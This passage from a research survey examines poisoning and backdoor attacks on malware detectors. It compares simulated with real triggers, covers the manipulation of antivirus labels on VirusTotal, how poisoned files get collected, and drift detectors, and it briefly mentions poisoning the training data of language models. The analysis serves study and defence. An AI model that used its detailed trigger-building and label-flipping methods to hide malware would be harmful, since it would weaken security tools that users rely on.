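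This interval covers only the randomness of training. A different 400 samples or a different 500 malicious programs would also change the result. To include that uncertainty, the researcher could either build a new subset for each run, which takes a lot of work, or repeatedly resample the attempted files and the test malware, retraining each time.

If a poisoned model misses 80% of the malware in its edited form and 46% in its real form, the gap is 34 points. But if a clean model already misses 3% of the edited form and 9% of the real form, the poison added 77 points in the simulation and 37 with real files, so its effect differs by 40 points.

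If a researcher dropped the 80 failed samples and 100 failed malicious programs from both sides of the comparison, the model trained on real files would miss 230 of the 400 working malicious files, or 57.5%, and the gap between simulated and real results would look much smaller. This is a valid way to measure how much side effects matter once a file exists, but it doesn't describe the attack as a whole.

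Finding no clear difference would not prove that the simulation was accurate. An interval for the difference from −15 to +17 points includes zero, but it also includes gaps large enough to change the conclusion. The researcher should decide beforehand on the largest acceptable gap, perhaps 5 points, and call the simulation accurate only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

### Unrestricted triggers, restricted triggers and built files

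Severi and colleagues tested poisoning attacks in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. They edited feature vectors with few restrictions, edited only 17 features that their tool could change in Windows programs, and built some real files.

The table below compares the first two kinds. Each attack poisoned 6,000 benign training samples, or 1% of the training set. The percentages show how much of the malware containing the trigger the model still detected, so a low number means a successful attack.

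| How the trigger's values were chosen | Model | 16 features, unrestricted | Up to 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that favour neither class | Decision trees | 0.02% | 55.8% |
| Rare values | Decision trees | 0.17% | 59.4% |
| A combination common in benign files | Decision trees | 0.06% | 83.2% |
| Rare values | Neural network | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| A combination common in benign files | Neural network | 11.1% | 84.6% |

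Restricting the features reduced the attack's success by 7 to 83 percentage points, depending on the model and the trigger, so no single correction could turn an unrestricted result into a realistic one.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the unrestricted figures are averages over five runs, while the restricted ones come from a later experiment on defences. Severi and colleagues describe the attack as only slightly weaker with the restricted features. In another experiment with those features, the decision-tree model still detected an average of 44.6% of triggered malware when the attacker could only query it. The researchers considered this attacker slightly weaker than one with access to the model's details, so the 55.8% in the table may understate what a well-informed attacker would usually achieve.

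They also report that doubling the poison to 2% of the training data made the restricted attack on the decision trees about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%. A gap can therefore be measured by the extra poison an attacker needs, as well as in percentage points. But more poison doesn't always help the attacker. With an unrestricted 16-feature trigger and values that favoured neither class, the neural network detected 21% of triggered malware after 3,000 poisoned samples, 37% after 6,000 and 54% after 12,000.

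For the third kind of result, the researchers randomly chose 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs and tried to add the trigger designed for the decision-tree model. They failed with 25 of the benign programs, and the other 75 kept their benign verdict in the sandbox. Only 47 of the malicious programs received the trigger and still behaved maliciously. The neural network's trigger required a smaller file than the decision-tree trigger did, and 44 of 100 malicious programs received it and still behaved maliciously. More than 90% of the failures across both models happened because the original file was already larger than the trigger required. Seven of the original malicious programs had shown no malicious behaviour before editing, so editing did not cause every loss.

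With the restricted trigger, about 44% of triggered malware got past the decision trees in simulation. If only 47% of malware can carry the trigger and still work, roughly 21% would get past them in a real attack. The 47% comes from a sample of 100 files, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 16% to 25%. The estimate also assumes that malware that can carry the trigger is as hard to detect as the rest, and that training on real files would affect the model in the same way as training on the edited vectors.

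Severi and colleagues did not test that second assumption for Windows programs, because they never retrained the model on the files they built. Their Windows experiments measure how much restricting the features weakens the attack and show that many of the files can be built, but they don't measure the difference in effect between simulated and real poison.

The PDF experiment came closer to comparing simulated poison with real files. The researchers trained on vectors extracted from documents they had actually edited, and the resulting model detected an average of only 21.1% of triggered malware when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. This shows that poison made from real files can work offline. With little extra work, the researchers could have completed the comparison by writing the same trigger into the documents' original vectors and retraining. They would have needed more than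 one run, because results varied widely at low poisoning ratios.

The Android experiment was also a restricted simulation, in which the researchers added permissions and hardware requirements to the vectors and removed nothing. The model still detected 42.9% of triggered malware when 2% of the training data was poisoned. A developer can add such entries to a real app by editing single lines of its manifest, so side effects are less of a concern than with changes to code. But the experiment did not compare training on edited vectors with training on rebuilt apps.

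### Why similar averages can hide a large gap

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both edited vectors and triggers made from real code, using the same ten families of Android malware. The attack is a selective backdoor, whose trigger is meant to hide the attacker's own malware family but no others. This makes the backdoor harder for a defender to notice.

The researchers used 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious apps, reduced Drebin's features to 10,000 and trained a neural network. They added the trigger to 100 benign apps, about 0.1% of the training set, and kept their correct labels. For the version based on real code, they extended Pierazzi and colleagues' method of inserting code fragments from benign apps and found usable fragments for 2,171 of the 10,000 features.

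The table gives the share of triggered malware that got past the model, first for the family the attacker wanted to hide and then for all other families. The trigger sizes for real code include the side effects.

| Family | Trigger size, vectors → code | Chosen family, vectors → code | Other families, vectors → code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 20 → 6 | 97.7% → 88.2% | 18.3% → 3.6% |
| Mobisec | 20 → 31 | 97.9% → 92.5% | 23.4% → 13.3% |
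| Adwo | 34 → 147 | 81.0% → 97.0% | 28.2% → 90.8% |
| Youmi | 26 → 98 | 80.0% → 92.6% | 47.6% → 87.5% |
| Cussul | 23 → 66 | 91.6% → 88.9% | 66.3% → 62.8% |
| Tencentprotect | 23 → 53 | 95.4% → 92.0% | 50.0% → 41.8% |
| Anydown | 17 → 32 | 95.9% → 69.3% | 14.0% → 28.5% |
| Leadbolt | 18 → 6 | 92.7% → 79.1% | 8.7% → 4.1% |
| Airpush | 47 → 80 | 74.2% → 100% | 12.3% → 99.2% |
| Kuguo | 27 → 73 | 96.8% → 99.8% | 41.2% → 91.9% |

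On average, the attack hid the chosen family 90.3% of the time with edited vectors and 89.9% of the time with real code, but the changes for individual families ranged from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 26. The average for the other families rose from 31% to 52%, which made the attack much less selective. Selectivity was what made the attack new, and it was often lost with real code. A paired test therefore has to cover every part of the original claim, including selectivity.

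Side effects probably explain much of this loss of selectivity. The four triggers that lost it were also the four largest, with between 73 and 147 features, while an ordinary app in the dataset has about 50. In a worked example for Mobisec, Yang, Chen and colleagues intended to add seven features but ended up with 31, because the code needed for those seven also introduced 24 others. Adding so many features from benign apps may also cause an unpoisoned model to classify malware as benign. The main results don't separate that effect from poisoning, which is another reason to test triggered files on an unpoisoned model.

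Yang, Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the search to penalise features likely to bring many others with them. The share of other families' malware that the Adwo trigger let through fell from 90.8% to 59.3%, although its success for Adwo itself also fell, from 97% to 87%. For the Youmi trigger, the share of other families' malware let through fell from 87.5% to 54.8%, and success for Youmi itself fell from 92.6% to 73.2%. An attacker who knows about side effects can therefore plan for them, and a simulation optimised without accounting for them may be a poor guide to what that attacker would do.

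The two sets of results differ by more than side effects because, for the version with real code, the researchers also restricted the search to features for which they had usable code and computed a new trigger. This is clearest for Plankton and Leadbolt, whose triggers shrank from 20 and 18 features to 6, which side effects alone can't explain. The researchers also calculated the final trigger by adding the recorded side effects to the intended features. They ran modified malware in emulators to check that it worked, but did not report how closely the calculated vectors matched those extracted from finished apps. The study is strong evidence that realistic triggers can work, and it suggests where simulated samples might differ from their real counterparts, but it doesn't measure that difference.

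A test by Yang, Chen and colleagues suggests that the gap between simulated and real attacks may also depend on the attacker's knowledge. The attacker had only part of the training data and used a neural network to design poison for a different kind of model. Access to 10% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed for some families when the feature vectors were edited directly, but with real code the attack was difficult at 10% and needed 30%.

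Simulated and real triggers can differ in attack success yet be about equally hard to detect. The researchers tested their backdoors against MNTD, a defence that trains a second model to tell poisoned models from clean ones. For three families, the defence in its stronger setting had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.55 against triggers in edited vectors and between 0.51 and 0.52 against triggers made from real code, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The extra features therefore didn't make these backdoors noticeably easier to find.

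### Files that work but never enter training

Tian and colleagues found that an attacker may need very few poisoned samples. They chose benign samples unlike typical benign files and gave them rare feature values. With 16 unrestricted features, 30 poisoned vectors among 300,000 benign ones reduced a neural network's detection of triggered Windows malware to 0.013%.

They then restricted the trigger to 16 features that an attacker could change in real programs, and took the benign samples from a separate dataset. Detection was still only 0.018%. The restriction made almost no difference, whereas it had greatly weakened the attacks of Severi and colleagues. On Android, the restricted attack did slightly better. With 100 poisoned samples, the model detected 0.045% of triggered malware, compared with 1.7% in the unrestricted test. An unrestricted attacker can copy a restricted one, so unless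 chance explains the difference, the unrestricted search evidently hadn't found the best attack. These results are for neural networks, and the Windows attack was much less effective when the researchers transferred it to decision trees.

The researchers built real files to check whether they worked, but did not train a model on them. Of 100 benign Windows programs, 88 still worked after editing and 12 failed. Of 100 malicious ones, 81 stayed malicious, 7 appeared benign and 11 failed; the published table does not account for the remaining one. All 200 edited Android apps worked in an emulator. Four antivirus products still classified the edited benign files as harmless.

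Tian and colleagues report that 84.5% of their Windows programs kept their behaviour, compared with 58.3% in the earlier study by Severi and colleagues. They attribute the difference partly to not having to enlarge files to a fixed size. However, they discarded programs that could not be given the required values, for example because they already had too many sections, while Severi and colleagues counted such programs as failures. The percentages therefore have different denominators, and the newer method may be less of an improvement than it seems.

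Even an accurate failure rate would be a poor guide to the effect on training, because some samples are more useful than others. In one test, a single well-chosen sample hid all the triggered Windows malware from the neural network, while adding large numbers of typical benign samples with the same trigger weakened the attack. If 12% of the files can't be built, the attacker might lose nothing or might lose the only samples that mattered. The study shows that usable files with the right features can exist and that edited vectors can poison a model, but testing whether the files themselves can do so would require retraining on them.

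Tian and colleagues also tested a way of choosing samples from *Being Single Has Benefits* (Shapira, Berend and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to hide specific malicious programs. The attacker finds the benign files whose vectors lie closest to those of the target malware, adds a random trigger to them and later adds the same trigger to the target. When Tian and colleagues used this method with one of the earlier triggers, which had eight features, and 300 poisoned vectors, the detector still caught 12.2% of triggered Windows malware. With the same trigger and their own choice of samples, it caught 1.5%. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between either method's vectors and real files.

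An attack on one specific program would need a slightly different paired test, because in each run the target either gets through or doesn't. The researcher could repeat the attack for many targets and count how often the two versions disagree. Suppose that, of 50 targets, 30 get through with both edited vectors and real files, 12 only with vectors, 2 only with files and 6 with neither. The two versions disagree on 14 targets, and the success rate falls from 84% with vectors to 64% with files. The 95% confidence interval for this 20-point gap is roughly 6 to 34 points, so with 50 targets the researcher could establish that a gap exists but would remain quite uncertain about its size.

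### Models that read the file itself

For a detector that reads raw bytes, editing the model's input is almost the same as editing the file. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) studied backdoors in two such detectors, the neural networks MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. They put the trigger at the end of each program or in the unused space between its sections, where it doesn't affect how the program runs.

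The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The first was a fixed sequence of bytes. Neither network easily learned to respond to it when the poisoned samples had correct labels, even when at least 30% of the training samples were poisoned, but it did work when the attacker could also change the labels. The second was a pattern in the features that the network computes internally, which many different byte sequences can produce. With perfect knowledge of the model and correct labels, 32 poisoned samples among 32,000 were enough to hide all 4,000 triggered malicious programs in the MalConv test set.

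This is evidence that an attack made of bytes can work offline, but the study doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real attacks because it has no simulation that sets the internal features directly. A researcher could add one by setting those features to the desired pattern, continuing to train the later layers, and comparing the result with training on real bytes. The comparison would show how much the attacker loses because bytes can only approximate the pattern and because training on real bytes can also change the layers that compute it.

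Where the bytes are placed also limits the result. D'Onghia and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could remove their triggers by blanking out every part of a program that doesn't contain code. They argue that this would also hide useful information from the detector, because malware authors often put encrypted or compressed code in unusual places. A paired test should therefore apply the defender's preprocessing to the real files, even when the network needs no separate feature extractor.

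### A fall in recall or a change of threshold?

A paired test can also mislead if it reports only one measure of success. Dolejš and colleagues (2026) found that a detector's recall, the share of malware it catches, fell from 0.947 to 0.860 when malicious samples in its training data were labelled benign, but stayed stable when the same kind of samples had correct labels. With the wrong labels, the detector missed 14% of malware instead of 5.3%, which is a serious change for anyone relying on it.

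However, the detector's ROC AUC was 0.992 in both cases. ROC AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The decision threshold (the score above which the detector calls a file malicious) rose, and the number of false positives fell. The detector may therefore have ranked files about as well as before but flagged fewer of them.

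A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose the original detector catches 947 of 1,000 malicious files and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 benign ones. After poisoning, it catches 860 and wrongly flags 5. The researcher then lowers the poisoned detector's threshold until it again flags 20 benign files. If it now catches 940 malicious files, 80 of the 87 lost detections were due to the threshold and 7 to worse ranking. If it catches 880, 20 were due to the threshold and 67 to worse ranking at that false-alarm rate.

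The unchanged AUC makes the first outcome more plausible but doesn't prove it. AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so it can hide a loss of detection in the small range of rates that a company would accept. It can also hide a backdoor, because most of the malware in an ordinary test set doesn't carry the trigger. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, reported separately for triggered and ordinary malware, would be more informative.

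A threshold effect can still do real damage. Suppose a company sets its threshold to allow a certain number of false alarms on its own labelled data. If malware labelled benign gets into that data and scores highly, it will look like false alarms, and the company will raise the threshold to avoid them. Malware that scores below the new threshold will then get through, even though the model ranks it correctly. This is relatively easy to fix, since the company can choose the threshold again using a small set of files with trusted labels. Repairing a model that has learned the wrong ranking would usually require finding the poisoned data and retraining.

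Dolejš and colleagues did not include a matched group of edited vectors, so their study shows the effect of the labels but not how closely a feature-space simulation would have reproduced it. Such a comparison should set the threshold by the same rule for both groups. If the researcher fixed it at 0.5 for the vectors but adjusted it for the real files, the difference in recall could come entirely from that choice.

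### Indirect evidence from evasion

Researchers have compared edited vectors with real files more directly in studies of evasion. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether training a PDF malware detector on simulated attacks protects it from attacks that use real documents. The training worked well for detectors based on a document's content but had limited success for those based on its structure. Protection improved when they identified features that an attacker could not change without breaking the malware and kept those features fixed in the simulation.

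*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) examined a similar question for text, network traffic from hijacked computers, and Windows malware. Training on unrealistic examples sometimes protected a model as well as training on realistic ones, but in other cases it helped very little. Both studies suggest that a simulation's accuracy has to be checked separately for each kind of data and detector, which fits the uneven results for poisoning above.

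The evasion results may not apply directly to poisoning. These studies tested whether simulated attacks are useful for training a defence. A simulation could be good enough for that and still give the wrong success rate for an attack, because a defence may only need examples that push the model in roughly the right direction.

The errors also accumulate differently in poisoning than in evasion, because a model can learn a side effect that many poisoned files share. An error too small to affect any single file's classification could therefore noticeably affect training. Conversely, varied side effects may cancel out across many training files, even if each would have spoiled an evasion attempt.

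Poisoned training files face looser requirements than evasive malware, so a gap between simulated and real results measured for evasion may be too large for them. It may be more accurate for the malware that later carries the trigger. A researcher with limited time might therefore build that malware first, since a backdoor is useless to the attacker if no working malware can activate it.

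## Testing whether poison gets its intended label and enters the training set

A file can be real, usable and effective as poison and still not enter the training set with the intended label. The label source may give it a different label, or the people who assemble the training data may never pick it. In the running example, 60% of the files got the intended label and the victim collected half of those, but both figures are made up. Researchers have measured how antivirus labels behave in some detail, but they know much less about whether poison gets collected, and most studies assume that it does.

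### Turning 70 verdicts into one label

VirusTotal lists each antivirus engine's verdict but, as *Maat* (2020) points out, does not label apps as malicious or benign. Dataset builders assign those labels, usually by choosing a threshold *t* and calling a file malicious if at least *t* engines flag it.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they handled the verdicts, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those labeled a file malicious if a single engine flagged it. Two papers required 40 engines, and four required half of all engines.

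A low threshold makes it easier for an attacker to get a harmless program labelled malicious, because only a few engines have to flag it, and harder to get malware labelled benign, because nearly every engine has to miss it. A high threshold has the opposite effect. Researchers who simulate attacks with false labels therefore need to state which labelling rule the attacker faces.

Clean-label attacks depend on the threshold too. If one false alarm is enough to label a file malicious, a harmless poisoned file can easily lose its benign label. Zhu and colleagues ran 80 copies of two harmless programs through obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code to make it hard to analyse. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these copies, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without obfuscation.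 An edit that leaves a program harmless can therefore still lose it the benign label if engines flag that kind of edit.

### How labels change over time

Zhu and colleagues also followed 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They had VirusTotal's engines rescan every file daily for 396 days and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. Verdicts changed about 2.6 million times, and more than two thirds of these changes came from engines changing a verdict and then changing it back the next day.

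Most of these changes cancel out when a dataset builder counts verdicts, provided that the threshold is neither very low nor very high.

| Engines needed for a malicious label | Files whose label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With any threshold from 2 to 31, fewer than 10% of the files changed label. These shares do not describe uploads in general, because the researchers chose the sample so that about half the files had been flagged by at least one engine on the first day. The shares also do not measure accuracy, because a file can keep the same wrong label.

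Waiting does not ensure a stable label. From day 50 to the end of the study, only about 9% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine. Around two thirds of all changes coincided with an engine update. But in 15% of cases an engine's verdict changed with the same version and update date, and the researchers could not explain why. Two identical label tests can therefore give different results by chance. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning each file on three consecutive days to remove brief reversals.

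A label test should record the verdicts both on the day of upload and on the day when the assumed victim would finalize its labels. Suppose that 60% of the 900 files in the running example have the intended label on the first day but only 35% still have it after a month. A victim that waits a month and collects half of the files with the intended label gets about 158 poisoned samples, instead of the 270 it would get on the first day. On the earlier curves, this lowers the attack's success rate against model B from 82% to about 60%, and against model A from 6% to 4%.

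The delay probably matters most to attackers who want malware to pass as benign. Zhu and colleagues made 120 new samples from known ransomware and found that the engines recognised them better after about three months than on the first day. The engines' results on harmless files changed much less. A false benign label on malware may therefore disappear before a careful dataset builder uses it, while a false malicious label on harmless software may last.

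VirusTotal also changes which engines it includes. *Maat* warns that a fixed threshold can lose its accuracy when this happens, since five detections don't mean the same thing once the set of engines changes. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found an example in scan reports from September and November 2019. The reports on two malicious apps no longer included some of the engines that had correctly flagged them, which affected the results of every threshold the study tested.

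These measurements are several years old, and the main ones cover only Windows programs. Zhu and colleagues also ran a smaller check on 2,071 Android apps over 46 days and again found that most label changes were brief reversals. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied label changes in a far larger collection. More recently, *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reported from company practice that VirusTotal's results change over time, which makes the family names derived from them inconsistent. This affects research on attacks meant to hide one malware family, because researchers can measure such an attack's success only if they know which family each sample belongs to.

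### Do engines copy one another?

A count of detections is most convincing if the antivirus engines detect files independently. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment that cast doubt on their independence. The company created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and submitted the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, according to Kaspersky, up to 14 other vendors were also detecting the files it had marked.

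The account comes from a company with a commercial interest in showing that its competitors copied it, and the experiment was small. But the experiment tested the label source directly with harmless files, and it suggests that one engine's mistake can spread to others.

Zhu and colleagues later found patterns consistent with this. Six engines gave nearly identical histories of verdicts for about 98% of the files. Business ties, such as the merger of Avast and AVG, explained some similarities, but Microsoft's verdicts also closely matched those of McAfee and Cyren, which belonged to other companies. Several engines, including F-Secure's, often changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. Zhu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove copying, because two engines might react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

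So a researcher testing poison can't treat engines as independent trials. EMBER2024's requirement of five products without known business ties removes some duplication, but it would not have separated Microsoft from Cyren. The researcher should apply the victim's whole labelling rule to each file and count the files that pass, because multiplying the separate engines' success rates can be very inaccurate.

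### The same attack on local engines and on VirusTotal

*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, published in September 2026, is unusually helpful because it compares a local replica with a live service. Yang, Wang and colleagues' system, Bi-Iocane, makes small edits to a program that change antivirus engines' verdicts but leave the program looking nearly the same to a learned detector. Training on the falsely labelled copies causes the detector to misclassify the original.

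When targeting one engine at a time, the edits removed the malicious verdict from an average of 91% of malware. They also made engines flag an average of 86% of harmless programs, but that average covers only the ten engines on which the method worked at all. It falls to 66% if the other three are counted as complete failures.

The local replica combined all 13 engines and labeled a file benign only if every engine did. The researchers then trained eight kinds of detector on data that included poison aimed at 30 malicious and 30 benign programs.

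| Poisoned files per target | Malware classified as benign | Harmless programs classified as malicious | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.17% | 58.33% | 56.25% |
| 25 | 83.73% | 80.42% | 82.08% |
| 100 | 96.66% | 87.50% | 92.08% |

The 96.66% figure covers only what happened after the false labels were in place, because the researchers had obtained the intended label for the poison aimed at all 60 targets. It is not the share of malware that an attacker could hide. If the 13 engines failed independently, only about 28% of malware could get past all of them, based on the success rates for single engines. The engines are related, so the real share may be higher, but it could still be far below 96.66%.

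The researchers also submitted the original and edited versions of the 60 programs to VirusTotal. Editing lowered the malware's average number of detections from 52.40 to 29.43 and raised the harmless programs' average from 0 to 25.90. Whether the edited files would get the label the attacker wants depends on the labelling rule, as the next table shows for files with roughly those averages.

| Rule for a malicious label | Malware with 29 detections | Harmless program with 26 detections |
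|---|---|---|
| At least one engine | Malicious, so the attack fails | Malicious, so the attack succeeds |
| At least five unrelated products (EMBER2024) | Malicious, so the attack fails | Malicious if five of the 26 are unrelated, so the attack probably succeeds |
| At least ten engines | Malicious, so the attack fails | Malicious, so the attack succeeds |
| At least half of 70 engines | Benign, so the attack succeeds | Benign, so the attack fails |

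Under the usual rules, the live check provides much better evidence that attackers can get harmless software labelled as malware than that they can get malware labelled as harmless. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not completely change malware's label. They estimate that covering about 70 engines would still require only tiny edits, but this doesn't show that all the engines would miss the edited malware. Only the last rule reverses the conclusion, and few of the papers in Zhu and colleagues' review used anything like it.

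The averages also hide differences between files. Thirty files with an average of 25.90 have 777 detections in total. With 70 engines, as few as nine of the files could have reached a threshold of ten while the rest fell just short. Most files probably did reach it, but the number that passed each common threshold would be better evidence. For the same reason, the average of 29.43 can't show whether any piece of malware escaped detection entirely. The averages also don't show how the engines would label the files after 30 days, which is when EMBER2024 would first accept a benign label.

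The local results probably differ from the live ones for two reasons. The replica had 13 engines instead of about 70, so the malware had far fewer chances to be caught. Local versions of the engines may also behave differently from those on VirusTotal. Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions for 36 vendors and found that they disagreed for every vendor. On two sets of obfuscated malware, the versions disagreed about 25% and 29% of the files on average, and for 25 vendors the VirusTotal version caught more malware. They ran the local versions offline, and the gap narrowed when they connected the machines to the internet. A replica may therefore make evasion look easier than it is.

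However, edits developed with 13 local engines changed the verdicts of about 23 engines for malware and 26 for harmless programs. This fits the evidence that many engines share information or methods, and means a replica with few engines can also understate how far an attack spreads.

### A ratio per target and a ratio for the whole attack

Yang, Wang and colleagues highlight a poisoning ratio of 0.06% per target, or 100 poisoned files for each program they wanted the detector to misclassify. But their headline success rate of 92.08% comes from models trained on poison for all 60 targets at once, about 6,000 files, which made up 3.711% of the training data.

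Both ratios are correct. The smaller one measures how much poison is needed to add another target, while the larger one measures how much the victim would have to collect for the experiment as performed, and how much a filter could detect. Every model learned from all the poison together, so poison for one target could also affect another.

The researchers tested two programs separately, the WannaCry ransomware and a Kaspersky scanning process. At the smaller ratio, 0.06%, all eight detectors misclassified both. This is direct evidence that 0.06% can be enough, though only for two programs. With about five poisoned files each, four of the eight detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program.

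The paper has no ethics statement. It doesn't mention marking the uploaded files or asking VirusTotal to delete them, as Lan and colleagues did when they tested AndroVenom, an attack on Android labels. The harmless samples came from a collection of widely used commercial applications and Windows system programs, so the live test gave dozens of vendors altered copies of other people's software, which created the risk to developers described earlier.

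### Which files a collector keeps

Even if a poisoned file gets its intended label, the victim still has to select it for the training set. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that VirusTotal received more than a million submissions a day, and they took 14,423 files from a single day for their study. If a collector chose that many at random from a million, an attacker who had uploaded 100 poisoned files that day could expect one or two to be included.

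The true chance could be higher, because many submissions are repeats or other types of file, and Zhu and colleagues considered only Windows programs that were new to the service. They took about half of their sample from files that at least one engine had flagged. Selecting files this way can make poisoned files with one label more likely to enter the training set than those with another, so a researcher should estimate the collection rate separately for each kind of sample.

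Removing duplicates may reduce the poison much further. Bi-Iocane uses many slightly different versions of one program. If a collector kept only one version of each program, the 6,000 poisoned files would shrink to 60, or one per target. The smallest dose in the experiments was about five per target. Comparing exact hashes would not catch these duplicates, since every altered file has a different hash. The collector would have to compare structure or content, as Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend. They did not test such a rule, and left duplicate filtering, later rescans, checks on where files came from and manual review for future work.

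They did test six defences against poison that had already reached the training set. Five of these removed the 5% of samples in each class that looked most suspicious, which would have removed all the poison if the defences had ranked it first. But the attack's average success rate stayed between 82% and 87% on the data labelled by 13 engines. Results vary with the poison and the filter. Dolejš and colleagues' filter removed 95.6% of high-intensity poison and kept 84.5% of the clean data. A study should also retrain the model on the remaining data, because the surviving poison may be the most effective part.

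### When analysts review the most unusual files

Human review is another obstacle to poisoning, but analysts can't examine every file. One way to select files for review is to use a drift detector, a model that flags new files unlike the malware classifier's training data. Analysts examine the most unusual files, and the company can then use them to retrain both the detector and the classifier.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulated a backdoor attack on this arrangement. In most of its experiments, analysts could examine 500 files from a month of new data, which was about 8% of the 6,212 Windows files or 12% of the 4,103 Android files. The attack succeeded only if the classifier called the triggered malware benign and the drift detector ranked it below the 500 most unusual files.

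Adding more poison rarely lowered the attack's success rate against the classifier alone. On Windows data, one of the attacker's methods for choosing a trigger succeeded 87.1% of the time with 100 poisoned samples and 91.3% with 1,000, while another succeeded 100% of the time regardless of the amount of poison. But when the attack also had to evade the drift detector, adding poison could lower its overall success rate.

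The reason lies in how the drift detector works. CADE, one of the two that they tested, uses a neural network to compress each sample into a short list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training pulls samples of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. CADE then compares a sample's distance *d* from the centre of a class with the median distance *m* of that class's training samples:

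anomaly score = |*d* − *m*| / (*b* × *m*)

where *b* is a constant. A file is unusual if its score is high for every class.

The network also has to reconstruct each original sample from its compressed form, so it must keep different samples apart. Yang, Lie and Papernot argue that there is too little room near the benign centre for many varied poisoned samples. The network learns to put samples with the trigger further out, and later places the attacker's malware there too. In one Windows experiment, increasing the poison from 100 samples to 1,000 raised the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre from 1.15 to 2.33 and doubled the score for the benign class.

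This did not happen in every setting. With a larger network and the same method for choosing the trigger, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The study shows that adding more poison can make an attack less successful, but not that it generally does. A researcher who knows only how the classifier responds could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

Most of the steps before training are assumptions in this study.

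| Step | How the study treats it |
|---|---|
| Building | Assumed. The attacker can raise 17 of 2,381 Windows features, or set any of 16,978 Android features to 1 |
| Labelling | Assumed. The victim gives every added sample its correct label |
| Collection | Assumed. Every sample added for retraining is poison, chosen as the most unusual of the attacker's own |
| Training | Tested, with results averaged over 30 runs |
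| Exploitation | Tested on feature vectors, against both the classifier and the drift detector |

The study also assumes that the attacker knows 10% of the original training data. The assumption about collection matters most here, because poisoned samples never compete with ordinary new files for a place in the training set. The largest Android experiment added 4,000 poisoned samples, almost as many as there were apps in the month under review. Yang, Lie and Papernot made this choice to isolate the effect of the poison. It suits a study of how the two models respond, but it provides little evidence of how much poison a company using a drift detector would collect.

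Their design does reveal a difficulty for the attacker, because a poisoned file must look unusual enough for the system to choose it for retraining, yet its trigger must later help malware look ordinary. Researchers who write poison directly into the training set test only the second requirement.

### Measuring access without sending poison

Researchers can sometimes measure whether a victim would collect data from a particular place without putting anything harmful there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this for large image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Their makers publish lists of web addresses instead of the images. Anyone who uses a list downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time, and some of the domains have expired since the makers compiled it.

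Whoever buys an expired domain can decide what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and recorded requests for the missing images, which showed that people were still downloading the collections. They did not supply poisoned images. They calculated from domain prices that an attacker could have spent 60 US dollars to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of these collections.

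This is strong evidence about access, but it doesn't show that every downloaded image would survive filtering, or that a model trained on the images would change as the attacker wanted. Researchers can test those questions separately on their own copies of the data.

Malware researchers could measure collection by following files that other people have already submitted to VirusTotal, since they can't use expired domains to study it. Suppose a researcher with access to VirusTotal's records lists 10,000 Windows programs that first appeared in one week, and finds the hashes of 120 of them in a public dataset from the same period. The collection rate would be 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Splitting the list by file type and number of detections would show which files the dataset's builders favoured.

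Labeling can be studied in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues released their daily verdicts, so anyone can apply different thresholds and waiting periods to them without uploading a file. The results would describe ordinary files, but an attacker's files might be labeled differently because of their origin or their resemblance to one another. Private collections are harder to study because usually only their owners can check what they contain.

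## Simulating poison for image, language and federated models

Malware researchers struggle to turn a feature vector back into a working program. This step is much easier with images and text, because the model takes the picture or document itself as input and neither has to run as a program. Researchers can make real poisoned images or text and train a model on them in private without putting anyone at risk.

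Other steps are harder to test. An image network's features may change during training, so poison that looked effective before training can stop working. Poisoned web pages reach a language model only if a crawler finds them and several filters accept them, and the model goes through further training before anyone uses it. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, an attack's effect depends heavily on how many devices the attacker controls.

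### Feature collision in Poison Frogs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to misclassify one chosen picture, the target, without changing that picture. They started from a picture of another class, the base, and searched for a poisoned picture *p*:

*p* = the *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

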